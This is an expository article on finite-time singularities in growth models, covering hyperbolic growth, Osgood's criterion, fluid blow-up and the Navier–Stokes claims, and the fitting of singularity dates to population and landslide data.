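# Finite-time singularities in population, technology, the economy and the Earth system: models, evidence and tests

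## What is a finite-time singularity, and how does it differ from exponential growth?

A finite-time singularity, or blow-up, occurs when a quantity in a mathematical model becomes infinite at a finite time, called the critical time, t_c. Singularities occur in equations for dripping taps, breaking materials and collapsing stars, and in some very simple equations for growth. Since 1960, researchers have fitted those growth equations to world population, economic output and share prices, among other things. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), one of the earliest of these studies and the best known, put the date at which human population would approach infinity at Friday 13 November 2026. The day was a joke (it was von Foerster's birthday), but the year came from a fit to two thousand years of population estimates.

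The equation's solution becomes infinite, but a real population or economy on a finite planet can't. Ordinary growth helps explain where the infinity comes from.

### The growth equation and its solution

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. As an equation:

dy/dt = s·y

Exponential growth follows the equation dy/dt = s·y, where y is the size of the growing quantity, dy/dt is the speed at which it grows, and s is a constant. The relative growth rate, (dy/dt)/y, is therefore s at every size. The solution is y = y0·e^(st), where y0 is the size at the start. At 1% a year, y doubles about every 69 years, and the thousandth doubling takes as long as the first. The curve rises without limit, but it is finite at every date.

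One small change produces the singularity:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The growth rate is now s·y^B, so it depends on the size y. The scale exponent B measures how strongly the growth rate rises with y. Setting B = 0 gives back the old equation, while B = 1 means that doubling y doubles the growth rate. (The 1960 paper used k = 1/B instead.) Growth with a rising percentage rate is called superexponential, and this kind, with B above zero, is hyperbolic.

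Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, a study of the world economy over the very long run, repeats an observation from the 1960 paper that helps explain why growth might depend on size. If two separate groups each grow at 2%, the two together also grow at 2%, so exponential growth needs no contact between the members of a population. Once the members affect one another, the growth rate starts to depend on the population's size. They may compete for food, which pushes B below zero, or copy each other's inventions, which pushes it above zero.

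The solution takes four steps.

1. Divide both sides by y^(1+B). The right-hand side is now just s.
2. The left-hand side, y^(-1-B)·dy/dt, is the rate of change of −y^(-B)/B. So y^(-B) changes at the constant rate −sB.
3. A quantity that changes at a constant rate follows a straight line: y^(-B) = y0^(-B) − sBt.
4. That line starts above zero and slopes downward, so it must hit zero. When y^(-B) is zero, y is infinite. Setting the line to zero and solving for t gives the critical time:

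t_c = 1/(s·B·y0^B)

The solution in terms of the critical time is y = [s·B·(t_c − t)]^(-1/B). Everything depends on t_c − t, the time left.

If y0 = 1, s = 1% a year and B = 1, then t_c = 1/(0.01 × 1 × 1) = 100 years, and the solution is y = 100/(100 − t). The level is 2 at year 50, 4 at year 75, 10 at year 90 and 100 at year 99. An exponential with the same starting level and the same initial 1% growth rate reaches only about 2.5 by year 90. The solution ends at year 100, and the negative values the formula gives after that have no meaning.

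Each doubling takes a fixed share of the time left before the singularity. In the example, where B = 1, that share is half, so the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. For other values of B the share is 1 − 2^(-B), or about 29% when B = 0.5. Von Foerster and colleagues pointed to this as the strong contrast with exponential growth, in which the doubling time is constant. The growth rate is 1/(B × time left), so in the example it rises from 1% a year at the start to 10% at year 90 and 100% at year 99.

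Infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time if each takes half as long as the one before, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2. Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, show this with a population of two that grows at 2% a year until it has doubled, then at 4% until it has doubled again, then at 8%, and so on. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, and the whole infinite series takes 69.3 years. The smooth equation with the same start (y0 = 2, s = 1%, B = 1) reaches its singularity sooner, after 50 years, because its growth rate rises continuously instead of only after each doubling.

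Any B above zero, however small, is enough to produce a finite-time singularity, as Johansen and Sornette (2001) stress in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. But a small B puts the date far away. In the example, B = 0.1 moves t_c from 100 years to 1,000. The date also depends on the starting size, which is why mathematicians call such a singularity "movable". If the example population were split into two halves that never meet, each half would have 200 years to go instead of 100. Under exponential growth, the split would not change the growth rate.

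### Four curves that start alike

Hyperbolic growth is easy to confuse with logistic and double-exponential growth. In the logistic curve, the standard model of growth under a limit, the growth rate falls linearly as size increases and reaches zero at a ceiling, as when grass limits the number of sheep on an island. Double-exponential growth falls between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Its growth rate rises by a constant percentage each year, so it accelerates forever but never reaches a singularity, as Roodman notes of one well-known model of population and technology. Superexponential growth by itself doesn't imply a finite-time singularity.

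All four curves in the table start at 1 and initially grow at 1% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 10, and the growth rate of the double exponential rises by 1% a year.

| Year | Logistic | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic (B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.105 | 1.105 | 1.111 | 1.111 |
| 50 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.32 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.50 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
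| 200 | 5.06 | 7.39 | 595 | no value |

At year 10 the largest gap is about half a percent. No population estimate from before the modern census is nearly that accurate, and few economic estimates are.

Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, writes the logistic equation as an exponential growth term minus a term in the square of the population, then changes the minus to a plus. With this change, the population goes to infinity in a finite time instead of levelling off. While the population is small, the squared term is negligible and both equations give nearly exponential growth. The curves separate noticeably only when the squared term has grown to a fair fraction of the other term.

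Early data can't settle whether growth is exponential or heading toward a finite-time singularity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) describes current exponential trends in the economy and AI as fully consistent with its model, which ends in a singularity. They are, but this is weak evidence for the model because the same trends are equally consistent with exponential growth that never ends.

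In the table, the hyperbolic curve lies above the exponential from the start because the two begin with the same growth rate. An exponential fitted to the whole record would instead lie above the hyperbolic curve for most of its course. For example, an exponential that goes from 1 to 100 over the same 99 years grows at 4.65% a year and reaches about 10 at year 50, when the hyperbolic curve is at 2. Sornette and Cauwels make this point about Bitcoin in 2013. An exponential fit gave an average growth rate of almost 700% a year, which was far too high for most of the period and too low for the end of it.

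A hyperbolic curve has no takeoff, although it looks like a long stagnation followed by one. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) plots the growth rate of such a curve and finds that it rises smoothly throughout, with no unusual acceleration at any date. This doesn't establish whether human history had one.

Exponential and hyperbolic growth are easier to tell apart on a logarithmic scale than on a plain graph, because exponential growth is a straight line and hyperbolic growth bends upward. For hyperbolic growth with B = 1, the reciprocal 1/y falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t_c. In the worked example, it falls from 1 to 0.5 at year 50, 0.25 at year 75 and 0.1 at year 90. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) treats a falling straight line of reciprocals as unique to hyperbolic growth, given good data over a long enough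 range. The test depends heavily on that condition, and it also assumes B = 1. For any other value, the straight line appears only in y^(-B), so one has to know or estimate B before drawing the graph.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

So far, "singularity" has had its mathematical meaning, a point at which the solution of an equation breaks down. The quantity itself need not become infinite there. Johansen and Sornette give an equation whose solution has a finite value, about 2.72, at the critical time, while its growth rate becomes infinite. In the growth models relevant here, though, the quantity does go to infinity.

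The second meaning is a change of regime in the real system. The equation describes the approach to some event well enough but fails at the event itself. Sornette and Cauwels give the example of a dripping tap. As a drop hangs, its neck thins, which raises the stress on the neck and makes it thin faster. The equation for this process ends in a singularity, but the real drop falls off. For Johansen and Sornette, singularities "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this view, the date of the singularity is the useful part of the result, and the infinity is a sign that some neglected factor has taken over.

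The technological singularity is different from both a finite-time singularity and exponential growth. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. From 1983 on, the writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for this, by analogy with the centre of a black hole, mainly to mean that people could not foresee what came afterwards. Neither idea requires growth to reach infinity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* points out that Good had no explicit finite-time model, and cites one by Ray Solomonoff from 1985 as a simple early example. It also mentions tests of the "singularity hypothesis" by the economist William Nordhaus, which didn't distinguish growth that reaches infinity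 at a particular date from growth that continues for ever without reaching it.

People still use the word "singularity" loosely. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" and described the transition as part of "one crazy exponential", but an exponential has no singularity in the mathematical sense.

### What a predicted infinity can mean in a finite world

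Predicting an infinite population is not enough reason to reject a model, because exponential growth also leads to impossible numbers if it continues long enough. Growth at 1% a year for 10,000 years, for example, multiplies a quantity by about 10^43. But an exponential model becomes absurd gradually, at no particular time, whereas a hyperbolic model must fail before a specific date that follows from its own equation.

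Suppose growth in the worked example runs into a hard ceiling before the critical time. It reaches a ceiling of 10 at year 90, a ceiling of 100 at year 99, and a ceiling of 1,000 at year 99.9. Once the ceiling is far above the present level, raising it tenfold delays the date very little. The critical time can therefore be informative even if the limit is known only roughly, provided that growth follows the equation right up to the limit. That is doubtful, because limits usually slow growth gradually. Johansen and Sornette themselves observe that the growth rate of world population peaked around 1970, some 80 years before the critical time they had fitted.

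Roodman discusses what a model of economic growth leaves out when it predicts infinite output. First, the equations treat growth as continuous, with every gain reinvested at once, whereas real investment and invention take time. If a computer steps the worked example forward a year at a time, output never reaches infinity, though the numbers soon become too large for the computer to handle. Roodman says the continuous approximation may be fine at 1% a year but useless at 1% an hour. Correcting for this removes the infinity but changes very little else, since output would still become enormous.

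The other omissions could change the outcome. People would surely change how much they invest as their circumstances changed radically, but the simple models hold such behaviour nearly fixed. They also leave out the limit that the flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior places on production. To see what a natural limit might do, Roodman added a stock of natural resources that renews slowly and that production depletes. The simulated economy begins to grow explosively, the resource stock plummets, and output falls to zero. He hopes the scenario is unrealistic, partly because nobody in the model reacts to what is happening. The simulation does show that growth can accelerate without reaching infinity, so the infinity in a simple version is not a logical reason to reject accelerating models as a class.

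A predicted singularity date can be read in several ways. Output may grow far beyond anything in the record and then meet some limit, with AI the most plausible cause in Roodman's view. Output may collapse. Or the system may only be less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, which is the reading Roodman leans towards. I think this breadth gives the "change of regime" interpretation most of its appeal and also its main weakness, because a population peak, an economic collapse and an AI takeoff would all count as the predicted transition. Unless a forecaster also specifies what kind of change is coming, evidence can contradict only the date.

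## Which systems reach infinity in finite time, and what stops them?

The equation dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) reaches infinity in finite time for every B above zero. Many other growth laws do too, and a short test distinguishes them from laws that grow fast but remain finite at any finite time. The mathematician W. F. Osgood established the test in 1898, according to *An Osgood's criterion for a semilinear stochastic differential equation* (2014).

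### Osgood's criterion

Suppose the speed of growth depends only on the present size, so that dx/dt = f(x), with f always positive. Crossing a small stretch dx then takes a time dx/f(x). Adding up these times from the starting size x0 to infinity gives the length of the whole journey:

T = ∫ dx/f(x), from x0 to infinity

*Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026) states that x reaches infinity at a finite time T if and only if the integral is finite.

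The table applies the test to three laws that differ only by a logarithmic factor. All start at x = e (about 2.72), where ln x = 1, so they have the same initial growth rate of 1 per unit of time.

| f(x) | Integral from e to infinity | Solution | Time to reach 10^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | infinite | e^(1+t) | 229 |
| x ln x | infinite | e^(e^t) | 5.4 |
| x (ln x)² | 1 | e^(1/(1−t)) | 0.996 |

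The growth law dx/dt = x ln x gives a double exponential, which passes 10^100 in 5.4 units of time but is finite at every date. With one more factor of ln x, the solution becomes infinite at t = 1. Because x (ln x)² is smaller than x^(1+B) at large x for any positive B, a positive scale exponent is sufficient but not necessary for a singularity.

The integral up to any finite size is finite, so whether a singularity exists depends entirely on how f behaves at arbitrarily large sizes. Nobody has observed population or output at such sizes, so the historical record alone cannot settle the question. The record is better evidence about the approach to a possible singularity. In the previous section's example (dy/dt = 0.01·y², starting from 1), a change in the law above y = 100 could prevent the singularity, but it would affect only the last of the 100 years.

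### Two quantities that speed each other up

Blow-up doesn't require any single quantity to accelerate by itself. Take two quantities, N and A:

dN/dt = aNA and dA/dt = bNA

If A is constant, N grows exponentially at the rate aA. If N is constant, A grows exponentially at the rate bN. When both can change, every increase in one raises the growth rate of the other.

Multiplying the equation for N by b and the equation for A by a makes their right-hand sides equal, so bN − aA is constant. In the simplest case that constant is zero, so aA = bN, and the equation for N becomes dN/dt = bN². This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1 and a critical time of 1/(bN0).

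For other starting values, let g_N = aA0 and g_A = bN0 be the initial growth rates of N and A. Then:

t_c = ln(g_A/g_N)/(g_A − g_N)

If both quantities start growing at about 1% a year, the singularity comes after about 100 years. If one starts at 1% and the other at 0.1%, it comes after 256 years. Kremer's model of population and technology relies on a feedback of this kind.

Johansen and Sornette analyse a larger system of population L, capital K, technology A and output. Capital and labour produce output, where capital has an exponent α between 0 and 1 and technology multiplies the effect of labour. A fixed share of output becomes new capital. Research adds to technology at a rate proportional to K^β·L^γ·A^θ, so θ measures how much existing knowledge helps research and β how much capital does.

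If capital and population are constant, technology reaches infinity in finite time only when θ is above 1. If capital can grow while population stays constant, the condition becomes θ + β > 1. For example, let θ = β = 0.75 and α = 1/3. Technology alone would grow as the fourth power of time, and capital alone as time to the power 1.5, both slower than exponential growth. Together they reach infinity at the same date, t_c, with technology growing as (t_c − t)^(−4.25) and capital as (t_c − t)^(−2.75).

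Johansen and Sornette then let population grow at a rate that rises with technology. In this version, any positive effect of people or capital on research produces a singularity, even if existing knowledge doesn't help research (θ = 0). I think that result is too strong to be useful, because it depends on a population growth rate that can rise without limit, whereas human births can't sustain growth of more than a few percent a year.

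The coupled model would explain why Johansen and Sornette's separate fits to population and to economic indices gave about the same critical time, because quantities that drive each other must blow up together. But Johansen and Sornette don't estimate θ or β from data, so this explanation is only a possibility.

### Passing a fold

Some systems sit still until an outside condition changes, and only then run away. The simplest equation for this, the "normal form" to which smooth systems reduce near such a point, is:

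dx/dt = m + x²

Here m stands for the outside condition, such as the load on a beam. When m is negative, the system has two resting points, at −√(−m) and +√(−m). If x starts below the upper point, it settles at the lower one, and if it starts above the upper point, it reaches infinity in finite time. As m rises to zero, the two points meet and disappear, which mathematicians call a fold.

When m is positive there is nowhere left to rest, and Osgood's integral gives the time for x to travel from minus infinity to plus infinity:

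T = π/√m

The passage takes 31.4 units of time when m = 0.01 and 314 when m = 0.0001. In the second case, x spends 312 of the 314 units between −1 and 1, because its speed there falls as low as m. A system that has just lost its resting point can therefore look almost stationary for a long time before it moves quickly.

The equation holds only near the fold, so it stops being valid before x reaches infinity. A real system will usually end up in some other finite state.

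### Blow-up at a point in space

A quantity that varies from place to place can become infinite at one point while its total stays finite. Whether this happens depends on whether one process concentrates the quantity faster than another spreads it out.

The heat equation with a power source is the standard example:

∂u/∂t = ∇²u + u^p, with p above 1

The term ∇²u spreads heat from hot places to cold ones, and u^p adds heat faster where it is hotter. Without spreading, every positive temperature would blow up, by Osgood's test. In unbounded n-dimensional space, a spreading hot spot fades roughly as t^(−n/2). The u^p term raises the temperature at a relative rate u^(p−1), which therefore fades as t^(−n(p−1)/2). The total of that rate over all future time is finite only if n(p−1)/2 > 1, or p > 1 + 2/n.

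Hiroshi Fujita identified this boundary in 1966. Below it, every positive starting temperature leads to blow-up, however small, while above it weak hot spots die away and only strong ones blow up. The boundary falls from p = 3 on a line to 2 on a plane and 5/3 in three-dimensional space because heat has more room to escape in higher dimensions.

In 1970 Evelyn Keller and Lee Segel modelled cells that gather into clusters, as slime moulds do. The cells wander at random, but they also release a chemical and move towards higher concentrations of it. In the simplest version the number of cells never changes, so only their density can become infinite.

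On a plane, the outcome depends on the total number of cells, M. In suitable units, random wandering raises the sum of the cells' squared distances from their common centre at the rate 4M, and attraction lowers it at the rate M²/(2π). The two rates balance at the critical mass, M = 8π, or about 25.1. Below this mass the cells disperse, while above it the sum falls at a constant rate and would become negative in finite time. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the solution must break down before then. With twice the critical mass and an average squared distance of 1 at the start, it breaks down within a quarter of a unit of time.

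### The Navier–Stokes question

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treating it as continuous instead of following its molecules. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth was still unknown in 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer.

Viscosity, a fluid's internal friction, smooths out its motion, but whirls can stretch and spin faster. A limit on total energy doesn't prevent infinite speed, because a whirl that doubles its speed while its radius halves has an eighth of the volume and half the kinetic energy.

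OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal AI system had proved that blow-up can happen. The claimed theorem is that, for every positive viscosity, a smooth outside force confined to a bounded region can set a resting fluid in motion so that its top speed grows without limit as time approaches 1, while its energy stays bounded. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches "like spaghetti". The force stays finite because the very large terms in the equation almost cancel. Clay's official statement of the problem allows such a force in a proof of breakdown.

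Hours before, the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had released a blow-up result, also with a smooth outside force, for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that their construction repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying ripples to an existing flow. The larger flow amplifies each ripple exponentially until it dominates, and the next ripple then grows on top of it. Infinitely many of these stages fit into a finite time, as do the ever-shorter doublings of hyperbolic growth.

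Outsiders have partly checked OpenAI's claim. The company released a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But a Lean check covers only the statements in the code. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a study by Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge, found that the code doesn't faithfully translate the written paper, for example at Lemma 8.6, so the code's verification doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

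This is probably not fatal. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. On 11 September, the Clay institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and its review would be "deliberately unhurried", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute's rules require at least two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians.

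The result leaves open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force. In a 79-page paper on 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed that it can. They hadn't released a data file that a key step needs, so nobody outside the team could check the claim fully. Even if all these proofs are right, water won't reach infinite speed. Before that happened, it would no longer be valid to treat water as a continuous fluid, and one would have to model its molecules.

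### What removes a singularity

**Saturation.** A limit can apply to the size of a quantity or only to its growth rate. A limit on the growth rate is enough to remove the singularity. If the worked example becomes dy/dt = 0.01·y²/(1 + y/100), the growth rate can never exceed 100% a year and Osgood's integral is infinite. The level reaches 10 at year 92.3 instead of 90, and 100 at year 103.6 instead of 99. It still passes a million before year 114, so the cap doesn't make the forecast much more believable. A limit on size has to bring growth down to zero.

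**Delay.** If people add to the growth rate only after 20 years, once they have grown up, the example becomes dy/dt = 0.01·y(t)·y(t − 20), with y = 1 before year 0. The growth rate during any 20-year stretch depends only on the values of y in the previous 20 years. Those values are finite, so y stays finite through that stretch and, by the same argument, through every later one. At year 100, when the original solution becomes infinite, the delayed one has reached only about 4.6.

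A delay prevents the singularity only if the most recent sizes have no effect on growth. If growth instead depends on an average of past sizes that gives the most weight to the latest ones, the singularity still occurs, but later.

**Ageing.** Old inventions may become obsolete and stop contributing to new ones. In a simple version, the strength of the feedback in the worked example starts at 1% and then fades by a fixed percentage each year. Three fading rates give three different futures:

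- At 0.5% a year, the singularity moves from year 100 to year 139.
- At 1% a year, y grows exponentially at 1% a year for ever.
- At 2% a year, y levels off at 2.

In general, blow-up occurs only if the feedback strength, added up over all future time, exceeds Osgood's integral. *A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations* (2010) discusses this extension to growth laws that change with time. Ageing therefore always slows growth, but only sufficiently fast ageing removes the singularity.

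Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, mention work by Ricard Solé and colleagues in which ageing prevents singularities in some cases. Earlier researchers had added ageing to explain why the number of US patents grew exponentially instead of hyperbolically. Bellina and colleagues reproduce the patent record with a combinatorial model of invention without ageing, so exponential growth in patents isn't good evidence of ageing.

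**Finite size.** Real systems have a limited extent and are made of parts with a minimum size. The Keller–Segel equations can predict infinite cell density, but cells can't pack more densely than their volume allows. Johansen and Sornette give the example of a coin spinning down on a table. An ideal coin would turn faster and faster, completing infinitely many rotations in a finite time, but friction with the air and the table stops a real one abruptly.

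They think similar effects explain the 80-year gap between the peak in world population growth and their critical time. They regard this gap as small, about 4% of the 2,000 years they studied. But they don't derive the 80 years from any property of the population, so they could have explained a peak in 1900 or 2030 in the same way. Yakovenko's cut-off for world population is more specific because it quantifies the rounding.

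**Discrete steps.** If growth feeds back at intervals instead of continuously, the equation dx/dt = x² becomes:

x(n+1) = x(n) + h·x(n)²

Each step multiplies and adds finite numbers, so x is finite at every step. The table follows the worked example with ten-year steps, so h = 0.1.

| Year | Continuous equation | Ten-year steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 1.80 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.29 |
| 100 | infinite | 6.13 |
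| 120 | no value | 19.7 |
| 140 | no value | 398 |
| 160 | no value | 26 million |
| 200 | no value | about 6 × 10^103 |

Once x is large, each step roughly squares it, so the number of digits doubles every ten years, and growth in the discrete version is roughly double exponential instead of hyperbolic. Shorter steps follow the original curve more closely. With yearly steps, x is about 30 at year 100 and passes 10^20 by year 110.

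Bellina and colleagues argue from this that singularities are a product of the continuous approximation. They apply a discrete recursion to a list of 27 "canonical milestones", from the first stars to the internet. The continuous fit has a singularity around 2057, but the recursion puts the next two milestones at about 2045 and 2065, so it continues past that date.

I don't think this example supports their conclusion. Discrete steps remove a singularity only if the steps can't keep getting shorter, and here they do get shorter. Each step is the waiting time until the next milestone, and with their fitted value each wait is about 0.66 times the one before. The waits run 45 years, 30 years, 20 years and so on, and they add up to about 133 years from the starting point in 1970. If the recursion continues, infinitely many milestones occur before about 2103, so the singularity has moved by less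 than 50 years.

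## Can a singularity date be estimated from data before it arrives?

Researchers estimate a singularity date by fitting a hyperbolic curve to past data and extending it to the point where it becomes infinite. A few exact data points would be enough to determine the date, but real data are noisy, and very different dates can fit them almost equally well. Landslides, eruptions, glacier break-offs, earthquakes and market crashes are useful tests of the method because researchers can check whether the event happens near the predicted date.

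### Three ways to fit the date

The hyperbolic solution has the form y = K·(t_c − t)^(−a), where K is a constant and the exponent a equals 1/B. In logarithms it is a straight line:

log y = log K − a·log(t_c − t)

Drawing the horizontal axis of this graph requires a value for t_c, so researchers pick a date, fit a line by least squares, and repeat this for other dates. The slope of each line gives an exponent, and the remaining errors show how well the date fits. Von Foerster and colleagues plotted world population this way, and so did Johansen and Sornette.

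The plot of 1/y assumes that a = 1 and gives the date directly. Yakovenko argues that the log-log plot is suitable for finding the exponent but not the date, and he uses the 1/y plot for world population. Physicists use the same plot to find the temperature at which a material changes phase. A 5% error in y is also a 5% error in 1/y, which is a small distance on the graph when 1/y is small. The latest points therefore constrain the date most, provided they still follow the line.

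The third method, maximum likelihood, chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. This requires an assumption about the errors. If they are independent and drawn from the same Gaussian distribution, the method gives the same answer as least squares. Johansen and Sornette found that the fluctuations in their data were strongly non-Gaussian and that maximum likelihood didn't solve their problem. In Roodman's model of economic output, by contrast, random shocks are part of growth itself.

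### The trade-off between date and exponent

The growth rate of a hyperbolic curve is a/(t_c − t), where a is the exponent and t_c is the singularity date. In the worked example (y = 100/(100 − t)), the exponent is 1 and growth is 2% a year at year 50, with the singularity 50 years away. An exponent of 1.5 with a singularity 75 years away also gives 2%, as does an exponent of 2 with a singularity 100 years away. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how the growth rate changes, which is much harder than measuring the rate itself.

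The table shows how well curves with the wrong singularity date fit the example when the data stop at year 50. Each curve matches the true one exactly at both ends of the data.

| Assumed t_c | Exponent needed | Largest error, years 0–50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.71 | 2.4% |
| 100 (true) | 1 | 0 |
| 120 | 1.29 | 1.3% |
| 150 | 1.71 | 2.5% |

If historical estimates can be 3% off for decades at a time, they can't distinguish a singularity 30 years away from one 100 years away. Data from closer to the event help a great deal. If they run to year 90, a curve that puts the singularity only two years too late is off by up to 4.5%.

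When Johansen and Sornette fitted world population data with every parameter free to vary, they found many solutions whose errors differed by at most a few percent. They therefore fixed the singularity date, t_c, at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn. All three fits captured the acceleration, but those with later dates matched the recent data better and the early data worse.

Their fits to a world stock index show the trade-off, with an exponent of 0.88 for a singularity in 2040, 1.01 for 2050 and 1.14 for 2060. These exponents describe the logarithm of the index. Yakovenko quotes the same three exponents as population fits for 2030, 2040 and 2050, but the table they come from lists only stock indices. He argues that exponents this close to 1 don't justify anything more complicated than a simple hyperbola. Setting the exponent to 1 removes the trade-off, but the date is then only as reliable as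 that assumption. When Johansen and Sornette left both the exponent and the date free for population, they got an exponent of 1.9 and a singularity in 2078.

### Adding oscillations

Johansen and Sornette tried to narrow the range by using the wiggles around the curve as well as its overall shape. Their log-periodic formula is:

y = A + (t_c − t)^m·[P + Q·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) − φ)]

The first part is a power law with exponent m. If m is negative, y becomes infinite at the critical time t_c, and if m is between 0 and 1, only its rate of change does. The cosine adds oscillations that get shorter as t_c approaches. Each peak is closer to t_c than the previous one by a fixed factor, λ = e^(2π/ω), which is about 2.7 for ω = 6.3.

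In principle, the dates of three successive peaks (t1, t2 and t3) are enough to find the critical time, whatever the exponent:

t_c = (t2² − t1·t3)/(2·t2 − t1 − t3)

Peaks at years 0, 50 and 75 give t_c = 100. If the third peak is really at year 77, t_c becomes about 109, so a two-year error in one peak moves the estimated date by nearly nine years.

There is a physical reason to expect such oscillations in breaking materials. Damage tends to grow in bursts, with pauses between them, as small cracks join into larger ones. The case for oscillations in population is much weaker, since Johansen and Sornette rely mainly on analogy with physical systems and on the better fit that oscillations give.

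With oscillations, their best fit to population gave 2056, and a second solution gave 2079. They then repeated the fit with some of the data removed. Dropping the oldest points hardly mattered, but dropping the newest ones did:

| Data up to | Fitted t_c | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| Late 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Their published estimate, 2052 ± 10, roughly spans all these fits except the one that ends in 1970. That range measures how stable the fit is when a few points change, not the probability that the singularity will happen in that window. The fits don't converge. Adding almost 30 years of data moved the estimated date 28 years later, so the predicted singularity was about as far away in 1999 as in 1970.

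Johansen and Sornette point out that the oscillating curve has about a quarter of the error of the plain power law. But it has seven adjustable parameters, against four for the plain curve, and the largest data set has only 19 points. They treat three of the seven as the important ones because the computer can calculate the other four once those three are chosen. This makes the fitting easier, but all seven are still determined by the data, so the oscillating curve should fit much better even if the oscillations are only noise.

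### Landslides

In an unstable slope, the weight of the rock stays the same while cracks reduce the area that supports it. The stress on the intact rock increases, so it cracks faster. In 1988 the volcanologist Barry Voight proposed an equation for processes of this kind:

acceleration = η·(velocity)^α

This is the hyperbolic growth equation applied to velocity, with α = 1 + B and a constant η. *Acoustic Emission Cascade Predicting Progression to Failure of Rock and Bone* (2025) notes that Voight meant it for volcanoes, but that it is now also an important basis for forecasting landslides and rockbursts (sudden failures of rock under high stress).

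If α = 2, the reciprocal of velocity falls linearly with time and reaches zero at the moment of failure. Fukuzono had published this "inverse-velocity" method for rain-triggered slope failures in 1985. For example, if a slope moves at 1 mm a day on day 0, 2 mm a day on day 10 and 4 mm a day on day 15, the reciprocals are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The line through them reaches zero on day 20, the predicted date of failure.

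Real slopes are less orderly and can speed up without collapsing. At Preonzo in Switzerland, a warning system based on velocity thresholds led to a timely evacuation before 210,000 cubic metres of rock fell on 15 May 2012. At Veslemannen in Norway, the authorities issued 16 red alarms between 2014 and 2019, and the slope collapsed only after the last one, so the other 15 were false. Thawing and water sped the slope up in late summer and autumn, and then it slowed again.

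Those alarms came from thresholds and expert judgement, not from a fitted singularity. The inverse-velocity method can also give false alarms, because it assumes smooth acceleration, and a slope that speeds up for only a few weeks looks like one about to fail. *Towards prospective failure time forecasting of slope failures* (Leinauer, Weber and colleagues, 2022) suggests checking whether successive forecasts begin to converge, as reliable ones do, or jump around. Such rules are hard to test because there are few events and geology varies from slope to slope, a problem that *When is a rock slope going to fail?* also raises.

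Qinghua Lei, a geoscientist at Uppsala University, and Sornette use the log-periodic formula, which they call the log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model, to deal with the stops and starts. They tested it on 109 past landslides, rockbursts, glacier break-offs and eruptions, and *LPPLS*, a summary of that work, reports that it significantly outperformed the plain power law. *A physics-based generalised failure law for forecasting catastrophic landslides* (Lei and Sornette, 2025) reports a similar validation on 49 historical landslides.

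The main weakness of these tests is that they include only events that ended in failure. Without slopes that accelerated and then settled down, they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, and false alarms were the problem at Veslemannen. The 2025 summary leaves real-time forecasting to future work.

*A robust multi-indicator framework for landslide early warning* (Lei and Sornette, 2026) partly answers this question by replaying three past landslides day by day, using only the data available at each date. It combines the LPPLS fit with two other signals, a growing share of large movements among the slope's daily velocities and the appearance of "dragon-kings", which are velocities too extreme to belong to the same statistical distribution as the rest.

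At Preonzo, the combined system would have turned yellow on 20 April, orange on 3 May and red on 9 May, six days before the collapse. The LPPLS fit was less useful because its estimates of the collapse date were widely scattered in late April and clustered tightly around the true date only on the last day. Lei and Sornette describe the improvement as "transient and limited".

At Veslemannen, the replay gave a red alarm about three weeks before the collapse and none in autumn 2018, when the slope also sped up. But it stayed mostly at orange from November 2018 to mid-August 2019, a long time to keep people prepared. The LPPLS estimates settled near the right date only in the final weeks.

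Because the LPPLS fit is this sensitive to noise and fitting choices, Lei and Sornette don't let it raise the warning level by itself. This is hard to reconcile with *A physics-based hierarchical framework for landslide early warning* (Lei and Sornette, 2026), which uses the fit for forecasts weeks to months ahead and the outlier test for the last days or weeks. The two replays support a much shorter forecast range for the fit.

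Lei, Sornette and colleagues had already claimed in *Dragon-king detection for real-time forecast of catastrophic rock slope failures* (2023) that the outlier test gives considerably fewer false alarms than velocity thresholds. They used data from Preonzo, Veslemannen and a third slope, Moosfluh in Switzerland. The 2026 study reuses the first two slopes, so it isn't an independent check of that claim.

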